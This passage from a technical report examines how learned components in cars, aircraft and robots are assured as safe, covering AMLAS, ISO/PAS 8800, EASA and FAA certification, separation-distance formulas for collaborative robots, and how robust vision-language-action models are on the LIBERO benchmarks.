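Even an attentive person needs time to take over from an automated system. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, and drivers who were using a handheld device took longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any urgency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

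The warehouse robot travels 4 metres in 2.7 seconds. Most of the drivers in these studies also received an alert, but a network that misses a person usually gives no sign of the error, so the supervisor has to notice the danger before reacting. A monitor that could raise a reliable alert could also apply the brakes without waiting for the supervisor.

People are more useful when the machine is already in a safe state. Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for a person's confirmation before it moves again, and a remote operator could guide a blocked robot around a fallen pallet. Neither task requires a quick reaction or constant attention.

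### When stopping isn't safe

The warehouse robot's fallback is simple because a stationary robot is usually harmless. But a robot that stops with a wheel on someone's foot keeps the foot trapped, and one that stops in a fire exit blocks the way out. Other machines have no simple safe state. An aircraft can't stop in flight, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision, and a legged robot falls when its power is cut.

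Where stopping is safe, designers can make the brakes engage whenever the power or the monitor's signal is lost. Many faults in the safety equipment then cause only a needless stop. If the machine cannot stop safely, the same faults leave it unprotected, so the backup needs its own working sensors, computer and power supply. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, for example, the safe controller has to measure the angles and correct the balance every 4 milliseconds while it is in charge.

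The backup may also need perception. A car that pulls over has to find the edge of the road and a gap in the traffic, which brings back the learned components that the backup was meant to replace.

The required reliability rises too, because the backup has to keep working until the machine reaches safety. Suppose an aircraft's network fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup then has to fly for an hour to reach a runway. To meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the backup may fail on at most one such flight in a million, even if the monitor never misses a network failure. If the backup never fails, the monitor may miss at most one network failure in a million, and testing that would take about 3 million network failures with none missed.

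## What approval bodies accept in cars and aircraft

A developer who has tested and analysed a network and added a monitor still has to convince someone else that the product is acceptably safe. Published guidance for cars and aircraft now sets out how to argue this for a single learned component. Its main value is that developers have to state their claims, the evidence for them and the limits of that evidence. The guidance can't make a network easier to test or interpret.

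### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used method, AMLAS, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It builds the argument in six stages:

1. Scoping: developers describe the system, its operational domain and the learned component's job. From the system's hazard analysis, they take the safety requirements that the component has to meet.
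2. Requirements: they translate these into requirements they can test on a network, covering both its performance and how well that performance holds up as conditions vary.
3. Data: they write down what the data must contain, then collect the data and check it against that description.
4. Learning: they train several networks, choose one using internal test data, and record their reasons.
5. Verification: people outside the development team test the chosen network on data that the developers haven't used.
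6. Deployment: the developers build the network into the system, test it again there, and make sure that the system can tolerate the network's errors.

Each stage produces one part of the safety case, and developers who find a problem at a late stage return to an earlier one. If the warehouse robot's network failed on kneeling people in stage 5, they could return to stage 3 and collect more images, or to stage 1 and exclude kneeling people from the operational domain. Excluding them takes the developers less work, but someone in the warehouse then has to stop people from kneeling.

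### From missed stop signs to a score for the network

ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI, in which a network must find traffic signs, mainly stop signs, in images from a self-driving car's camera.

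The analysis starts with the whole car. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles and estimate how many it will encounter over that distance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the maximum permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins does not specify these numbers, but if, for example, the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and encounters 200, it may miss one sign in 200.

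The network gets many chances to detect each sign, so the engineers next work out how many frames the decision software needs before it acts. They also work out how far from the sign the car must start braking if it is travelling at top speed on a bad road surface. Hawkins therefore requires the network to detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

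This step from signs to frames is the weakest in the example. Suppose the car approaches at 30 miles an hour and has to begin braking 30 metres from the sign. At ten frames a second, it gets about 37 frames before that point. If the network misses the sign in 5% of frames at random, the chance that it misses it in more than half of them is less than one in a trillion. But if one sign in 20 is so faded or overgrown that the network misses it in every frame, the car misses ten times as many signs as the assumed limit allows, even though the network still detects signs in 95% of frames. A separate limit on the share of signs that the network misses in most frames would solve this.

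The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car doesn't obey a sign meant for another road. And it mustn't report signs that aren't there, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Hawkins writes that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that false signs may appear in fewer than 1% of frames, which still allows almost one every ten seconds. But "probability" could also mean the confidence that the network assigns to each detection, in which case it may report any number of false signs as long as it is never more than 99% confident in them.

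The developers then combine the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which they can calculate on test images. It reflects recall (the share of real signs that the network reports), precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and how closely the network's box fits the sign. For one type of sign, the score is the area under a graph of precision against recall. Hawkins sets the minimum at 0.90.

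That minimum score looks too low. A network that never reports a false stop sign but misses 10% of the real ones scores 0.90 and passes, but if all the test images show signs within 80 metres, the original requirement allows it to miss only 5%. Hawkins does tell developers to check that the minimum score satisfies the original requirements.

### Data, verification and known weaknesses

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Hawkins's example groups the data requirements under four properties.

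| Property | What the data must contain | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images like those from the car's camera, with only UK signs | Used about 52,000 images from German roads, taken with a comparable camera, and removed signs not used in the UK |
| Accuracy | Boxes that enclose the whole sign, including hidden parts | Trained the people who drew the boxes and checked a random sample |
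| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed limit signs |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

Completeness is much harder to achieve than it looks from the table. Hawkins's simplified list has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The original images cover 43 types of sign, with an average of about 1,200 images per type, fewer than one for each combination. Some combinations can't occur, but the list also leaves out conditions such as snow.

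Checking data for relevance also leaves a gap. Stop signs stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. Removing irrelevant signs doesn't correct for this difference, so a network might still learn to expect signs on the right.

For verification, people who took no part in the development build a separate set of images that includes extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A tool called DeepCert adds more and more haze to the images until the network's score falls too low. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

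Someone still has to find out what thickness of real fog that setting represents and how well people drive in it. Ghalan and colleagues found in their steering tests that artificial fog can be misleading.

ISO/PAS 8800 then requires the developers to report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole car. That team can add another source of information or restrict the car to driving in lighter fog. A restriction works only if the car can measure the fog, so the car may need a different sensor.

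### Where the argument rests on judgement

The example is most useful where it exposes gaps. An assessor can trace a requirement about stop signs to the data and discover that some of the heavy-rain data is synthetic. They can also find out who built the verification set and at what point the network failed. Without a structured argument, these facts might be scattered across several teams' files.

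It is weaker at showing whether the evidence is enough. Engineers have to judge how many missed signs are acceptable, whether the German camera is similar enough, and whether the synthetic rain is realistic. They also have to judge whether the images are "sufficiently representative", the first requirement in the data specification, because no calculation can determine what is sufficient.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory that make such doubts explicit. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater" and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the network misses 8% of frames. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but gives a reason to distrust its support, such as test images that all came from Germany. Developers record each defeater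 in the argument and either answer it with more evidence or accept less confidence.

It is unclear how much separate doubts should reduce overall confidence in an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this calculation as a research topic. In many cases, people simply judge whether a doubt still matters. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same argument, and a complete argument isn't necessarily convincing.

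### What car regulators approve

ISO/PAS 8800 adds to two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, as with most of a network's errors. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should address, but lets developers choose how to address it.

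None of these gives a manufacturer permission to sell a car. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and no federal body approves driving software before sale. Europe, Japan and many other countries require approval under UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways. An amendment in 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the car tested on a track and on the road. The UN forum responsible for these rules planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation that would require a safety case for the whole driving system.

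Car regulators therefore mainly judge the complete vehicle, and a neural network inside it doesn't need its own approval. Aviation authorities also approve complete aircraft, but they expect separate evidence about how developers built each piece of software, so they have had to decide what evidence to accept for a learned component.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements and show sufficient generalisation and robustness.

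The process extends the V-model that engineers use for ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two connected Vs, which form a W:

- Going down the first V, developers write requirements for the learned component, define its operational domain, prepare the data and train the model. They come back up by checking the trained model against those requirements.
- Going down the second V, they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft. They come back up by testing it there, first as part of its system and then in the aircraft.

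In the middle of the W, developers have to show that the converted model still performs as well as the trained one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing each piece of software separately can't show this, so developers have to check it after they put the pieces together. If they later change the computer, they have to work out which evidence is still valid.

To keep assurance manageable, EASA treats the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. The rest of the aircraft's software follows the existing standards.

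Engineers can't trace a learned output to a line of code, so they show instead that it occurred within the operational domain, the conditions the developers had declared and tested. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about EASA's latest concept paper, explains that EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is imperfect because it shows that someone tested the network in those conditions, but not why the network gave a particular answer.

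Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an early study by EASA and Daedalean in which an aircraft-detection network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The mistake was understandable because the developers had trained the network on pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular mount. Explainability methods revealed the error. Records of the training data could then help engineers explain it, and the remedy would be to add pictures of other helicopters or of cones.

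EASA also asks developers for numerical generalisation bounds. Its own research project found that these bounds are useless for large networks, so developers have to rely mainly on extensive testing. Where they can't fully explain how a model works, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

### Why the two highest levels are excluded

EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance levels C and D, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before installation. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

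The table adds the failure rates that aviation guidance associates with each level, and the testing that the 3/T rule would demand.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | One in 10 million | 30 million |
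| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | One in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | One in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Authorities don't apply these rates to software, and EASA didn't derive its limit from them, but the limit falls close to where testing becomes impractical. Waymo's whole fleet has driven for roughly 14 million hours, which is far more than testing would take for level C but less than half of what it would take for level B.

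The planned international standard has the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee had earlier described why existing standards don't fit learned systems. The new standard would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Developers still have to start with a conventional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE say one reason is that the technology is new.

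The first issue also excludes models that keep learning in service, and it leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for a second issue. It does not cover information security either, so a developer could follow the standard completely without considering whether someone could fool the network with a printed pattern.

The standard is late. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the group's next meeting is on 7 December. Reports on example applications and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

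### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest example of what an authority has accepted comes from the United States. The avionics company Collins Aerospace makes a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. A poor recommendation has little effect on safety because the pilot decides whether to follow it, and the function is at level D.

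Collins first sent the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it uses for questions about a project that its rules don't cover.

The FAA had thus approved a way to show compliance, not a finished product. Darren Cofer, who wrote this account with two others, works for Collins. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, described the project similarly at an industry conference. The project took more than a year of direct work with the FAA and was meant to test the route to certification, since the function itself wasn't new.

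The project shows that existing US rules can accommodate a neural network, but it is much weaker evidence about harder cases. The old algorithm can supply the right answer for any flight, so the developers can generate as much test data as they like and measure every error. The network is also small, its weights are frozen, and its inputs are presumably quantities such as aircraft weight and wind. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has only one of these advantages, its frozen weights.

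The case also depends on the pilot's judgement. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. Too much trust would do little harm in a system that suggests cruising altitudes, but it could do a great deal in one that warns about traffic.

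### The European and American routes

EASA began with general guidance, publishing plans for AI in 2020 and 2023 and concept papers with detailed objectives in 2021 and 2024. The concept papers aren't binding, but EASA uses them in individual projects while formal rules are being prepared. It does this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover.

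In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the consultation document NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI across all industries. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

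In its 2024 plan, the FAA tells developers to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, to start with functions that can do little harm, and to settle new questions one project at a time. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed before installation, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and will at first consider only learned AI.

Both authorities helped to draft the joint standard, but EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics that it wants developers to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The right-hand column lists what each might mean for the cruise-level adviser.

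| Characteristic | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its recommendations match the old algorithm's? |
| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operational domain, and what outside it? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be on flights that aren't in the data? |
| Confidence | How certain is each recommendation, in statistical terms? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the altitude change if the wind reading is slightly wrong? |
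| Completeness of the data | Do the data cover the whole range of valid weights and winds? |

According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring systems that use it "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The concern is reasonable, because a team can follow an excellent process and still get a network that detects orange vests instead of people.

The FAA's approach works for a cruising altitude at level D, where measurements of the finished model can settle these questions. But at level A, those measurements would require the impossible amounts of testing in the earlier table, so some evidence about the process would also be needed. The approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. EASA requires tests of the finished model, the committee describes its draft as performance-based, and Collins had to document its training process for the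 FAA.

The main burden for manufacturers is having to satisfy both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace companies, warn that doing the approval work twice could make some uses of machine learning uneconomic. They want the authorities to run joint trial projects and accept each other's findings under their existing safety agreement.

### Advanced automation and the first European approvals

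EASA uses a separate scale from its assurance levels to rate how much authority people give the machine. At AI level 0, the system processes information in the background. At level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions, and at level 2 it can act on its own under a person's supervision. At level 3, called advanced automation, a person has little or no part in the operation as it happens. An AI level 1 system can still be critical, for example if a pilot depends on it to find the runway in fog.

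On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning and systems that reason from explicit rules. Comments closed on 12 August. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) had projected this guidance for the end of 2025 and the rulemaking based on the earlier papers for the end of 2027.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two replacements for the human who monitors the system at level 3. One is a remote supervisor who steps in only after an alert. This depends on a reliable alert and a person who can react in time. The other is an independent system that does the supervisor's job. This is a runtime monitor, and developers would have to show that it doesn't fail together with the system it supervises.

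The draft also cautiously provides for ready-made models, including large language models, in less critical uses. Unlike frozen networks, these models can change while in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may change such a model without telling the company that uses it. The safety case would then describe a model that is no longer in service.

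Approvals have come more slowly than guidance. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of the year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named two likely candidates: a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Yet EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work on AI lists papers, proposals and research, but no approved product. EASA may have approved one without listing it there, but a regulator would probably want to announce its first approval.

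### Are the limits too strict?

The argument for the limits is that nobody has shown how to provide the evidence required at levels A and B by testing, proof or examining the weights. Airliners are also already very safe, so a new system could reduce safety far more than it could improve it. Head (2025), reporting on a preview of the FAA's framework for automated aircraft, writes that the agency doesn't assume automation is always safer.

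Starting at the lower levels also builds a service record, which argument alone can't provide. Certified learned components don't yet have a record from which to judge how well learning assurance works. A few years of using cruise-level advisers and runway warnings would begin to build one at little risk.

The opposing case is that accidents continue while regulators wait. Bezzecchi and colleagues list possible benefits for helicopters, including finding casualties in difficult conditions and detecting obstacles the crew haven't seen. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, argues that regulators should judge a learned component by its role in the whole system. At the conference Evans attended, the head of the avionics company uAvionix warned that slow certification could hold back technology before anyone can demonstrate its safety benefits.

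The traditional approach is flawed because it assesses the consequences of a system's failure but gives no credit for the accidents the system prevents. EASA's draft would change this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case.

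This exception seems sensible if the claimed safety benefit rests on evidence and not on the developer's forecast. The essay also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. A traffic detector could be tested this way by comparing its silent warnings with what the crew saw and what radar recorded.

The limits may also do less harm than the critics suggest. Suppose a helicopter crew notices nine out of ten power lines in time, and a learned detector would warn them of half of the rest. The detector misses far too many lines to be the crew's only protection, but adding it to their own lookout halves the number that go unnoticed. If it fails, the crew is no worse off, provided they still look out as carefully as before. An assessment might well place such a warning at level C or D, where EASA already accepts learned components. The limits mainly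 affect systems that replace the crew's own lookout or take control of the aircraft, for which the evidence is weakest.

The stronger complaint is about the lower levels, where a company seeking approval for a level C warning system today has no published international standard to follow. It may need to negotiate its evidence with two authorities separately, and it can't be sure how long either will take. Finishing the standard would help these systems more than opening levels A and B to neural networks.

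## Robots that work near people

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and for most of that time the main safety measure was to keep people away from them. Engineers have since developed ways for people and robots to share a space, and the established methods don't require the robot to recognise anyone.

### Fences, scanners and shared space

The simplest safeguard is a fence with a switch on its gate. Opening the gate cuts the robot's power, so safety depends on the switch and the power circuit, whatever the robot's software does.

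A laser scanner can replace the fence. It sweeps a beam across a plane, measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, and triggers a stop when something comes too close. It reacts to a pallet and a person in the same way, so its makers can certify it by conventional methods. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a sensor in this role has to meet a performance level under ISO 13849, like any other part of a safety function.

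ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, offers two ways to work without a fence. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before anyone can touch it, while power and force limiting allows contact below set limits on force and pressure.

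### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance between the robot and the nearest person:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + C + Z

C is how far part of the body can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For example, when someone leans forward, their arm is well ahead of their shins, which are what a low scanner detects. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, it has to assume 1.6 metres per second.

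The warehouse robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes for another second, as before. Leaving out C and Z, it needs:

1.6 × 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.92 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.97 metres

The person covers almost two-thirds of this distance by walking while the robot is stopping. Each extra 0.1 seconds of detection time adds about 0.31 metres, because both keep moving.

Detection time matters even more for fast robots. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates that a UR10e robot arm moving at 5 metres per second needs to be 24 centimetres from a person to stop in time, before any allowance for the sensor. That figure looks optimistic because it assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres, whereas steady braking over the assumed tenth of a second would take 25 centimetres. A sensor that took a tenth of a second to detect someone would add another 66 centimetres, more than everything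 else combined.

Simple systems divide the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a scheme in which the robot runs at full speed while people are far away, slows down when someone enters a middle zone, and stops when they enter the inner one. More advanced systems continuously recalculate how fast the robot may go.

### Limits on force and pressure

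A robot that may touch people has to move slowly enough not to hurt them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn the force limit for a part of the body into a speed limit. The calculation treats that part of the body as a spring with stiffness k:

maximum speed = force limit / √(m × k), where m = robot's mass × body's mass / (robot's mass + body's mass)

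Both masses are "effective" masses, meaning the share of the weight that takes part in the collision. Suppose the force limit is 280 newtons (about the weight of 28 kilograms), the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the person's upper body is 40 kilograms. A light robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms could then move at 0.84 metres per second, but a loaded warehouse robot of 200 kilograms could move at only 0.31. If the person had their back against a rack and couldn't be pushed away, the warehouse robot's limit would fall to 0.13.

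Force limits suit light arms, while a heavy mobile robot has to keep its distance from people to work at a useful speed. The limits also depend on what the robot is holding. A knife concentrates the force on a tiny area, so it could cause a serious wound at a speed that is harmless with an empty gripper.

### When a network has to recognise people

The robot can keep a safe distance without recognising anyone if it treats every obstacle as a person who might walk towards it, but this makes it slow. The table shows the highest speed from which the warehouse robot could stop in time, again leaving out C and Z. Its normal speed is 1.5 metres per second.

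| Distance to the obstacle | If it may be a person walking towards the robot | If it is a stationary box |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 metres | 1.04 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 metre | 0.48 m/s | 1.46 m/s |
| 0.5 metres | 0.14 m/s | 0.96 m/s |

A robot that could tell people from boxes could approach a box one metre away three times as fast as one that couldn't. A robot that picks things up needs this ability even more, because it can't stop for everything within reach.

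The detector then becomes the safety function. If the network mistakes a person one metre away for a box, the robot may move at 1.46 metres per second when it should be moving at less than 0.48. The network must meet the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, yet it has every weakness described so far. Its test results may not hold in a new building, nobody can tell from its weights whether there is a posture it fails to recognise, and a printed pattern may hide someone from it.

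Cameras can also be slow to detect people. At ten images a second, each extra image the software waits for before reacting adds 31 centimetres to the separation distance. If the network misses someone in five images in a row, the robot needs another 1.55 metres, more than half the original distance.

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) applies the distance formula to a camera system that monitors a small robot arm. When the arm is moving at half a metre per second, the system has to stop it if someone comes within about 80 centimetres. The formula allows for late detection and for errors in the person's position, but it has no term for a person the system never detects. Engineers deal with that possibility separately for a certified scanner, through its performance level, but they don't know how to demonstrate one for a neural network.

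### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot can't simply cut its power in an emergency, because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints.

A rigid post 1.75 metres tall, about the height of the humanoid robot Digit, takes little more than a second to fall from a lean of five degrees, and its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A jointed robot would probably crumple rather than topple, but it could still injure someone standing less than its height away, even if it was standing still before it fell.

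Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that engineers first added a safety controller outside the humanoid robot Digit, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. They then moved the controller on board and added a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d (PL d), the level the warehouse robot needs.

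A controlled halt is much better than a fall, but it makes balancing part of the safety function. The legs, the balance sensors and the software that coordinates them must keep working until the robot is stable. Neither account gives a performance level for balancing. A controlled halt also can't help if the emergency is a failed knee motor.

Stopping may also take longer. If a robot needs two seconds to sit down instead of one second to brake, an approaching person covers another 1.6 metres before it stops.

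*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, September 2026), a Bloomberg story, described legged humanoids as less predictable than similar robots on wheels and a bigger safety risk near people. Wheels avoid most of this problem on a level warehouse floor. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety, including ways to cope with falls and hardware failures. Fewer dealt with standards, security or social questions.

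### How vision-language-action models work

Conventional robots use separate programs to perceive their surroundings, plan a movement and carry it out, and engineers can write requirements for each. A vision-language-action model does most of this in one network. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, describe the usual steps:

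1. Encoders turn the camera images, the written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers in a shared format.
2. A large model, already trained on pictures and text from the internet, combines these lists.
3. A decoder turns the result into a series of movements. Each movement typically consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.
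4. A conventional controller keeps the commands within the robot's limits on speed and joint angles, then drives the motors.

Most of these models learn by copying demonstrations, usually recorded while a person operated the robot. Li and colleagues give the training loss, which is the average over the demonstrations of:

− the sum over all steps of log(probability the model gave to the demonstrated movement)

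Training reduces this loss by making the demonstrated movements more probable. Nothing in the formula represents harm or the demonstrator's reasons for moving a particular way. If someone carries a cup of coffee around a laptop, the model learns the path, but the data don't show whether the person was protecting the laptop or just taking a convenient route.

This makes such a model very hard to specify. Engineers can write down the stop function's trigger, reaction and time limit, but for "clear the table" they would have to cover every object, layout and wording, and every outcome people would find unacceptable.

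A robot may pass a test once and fail it the next time, even with the same images and instruction, because many newer models generate each series of movements by starting from random numbers and refining them. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift towards this method, which produces smooth motion.

The delay between observations is a more immediate problem near people. The model π0 outputs up to 50 movements at a time. At 20 movements a second, a robot that carries out all 50 before processing another image moves for 2.5 seconds without reacting to anything new. A person can walk 4 metres in that time, so the robot needs a faster system for detecting people.

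### Success when conditions change

Many published tests of these models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a named item in a basket. Several models now succeed about 98% of the time. But Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* that in six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the target object is in exactly the same place in all 50 test runs.

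In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one kind of condition at a time, still in simulation. The table shows how often three of their ten models succeeded.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
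| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout of objects | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Camera position matters in practice because knocking a camera or refitting it at a slightly different angle changes the model's input. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the main camera moved.

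The fairly good results for changes in wording are misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved picking up a named object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to reach for the original object. The model had learned which movement went with which scene, a form of shortcut learning. A robot like this working near people may continue its usual movement after someone tells it to do something else.

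Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found the same pattern in a separate set of simulations. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% when objects moved. After the researchers removed the target object, a robot still reached for where it had been and closed its gripper. In a real workplace, somebody's hand might be there. A newer model, π0.5, did better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks.

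Models released in 2026 are clearly more robust than earlier ones, but they handle some changes much better than others. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded in 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tests, with 95% success under changed lighting and 66% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 88% overall for another model, with 96% when the robot started from a different position but only 61% with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 89% of tests with reworded instructions but 10% of those with a moved camera.

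LIBERO-Plus has a flaw. In 85% of its tests, the software adds technical settings to the instruction, so a model may receive a request for soup followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Ide and colleagues removed this text and repeated the tests. For one small model, success on object tasks rose from 7% to 59%. But success changed by at most 8.2 percentage points for eight of the ten models tested, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the main conclusions about those two still hold.

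Ide and colleagues then moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only the positions from which another model could usually do the task. X-VLA and π0.5 had both scored about 98% on the standard test, but with the object moved, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

The result for π0.5 also depended on how often it received a new image. After the object moved, it succeeded 40% of the time with its default setting of 50 movements per image, compared with 89.5% with ten. A buyer who knows only the model's name and standard score can't tell which figure applies.

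Customising a model can also make it less robust. After Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded in every standard test of that task, but its success rate with a moved object fell from 93% to 35%. A company that adapted a robot to a customer's site and repeated only the standard test wouldn't notice the drop.

These figures all come from simulation, and they show that a high score is weak evidence of performance under slightly different conditions, which a safety case would need evidence of. They don't measure the rate of dangerous failures, because most failed attempts to pick up soup hurt nobody. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes RoboArena, an effort to get closer to real use by running tests on the same type of physical robot at seven institutions.

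### Successful runs that go badly

A robot can also complete its task in a dangerous way. Valle and colleagues had three experts rate 908 successful simulated runs by three models. In some runs, the robot hit other objects, dropped things repeatedly or apparently succeeded by luck. All of these runs would pass a test that checks only whether the object ends up in the right place.

The team then tried eight measures of uncertainty and five of quality that a computer can calculate. One uncertainty measure uses the probability that the model gives to its preferred choice for each part of a movement:

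uncertainty = 1 − average of the highest probabilities

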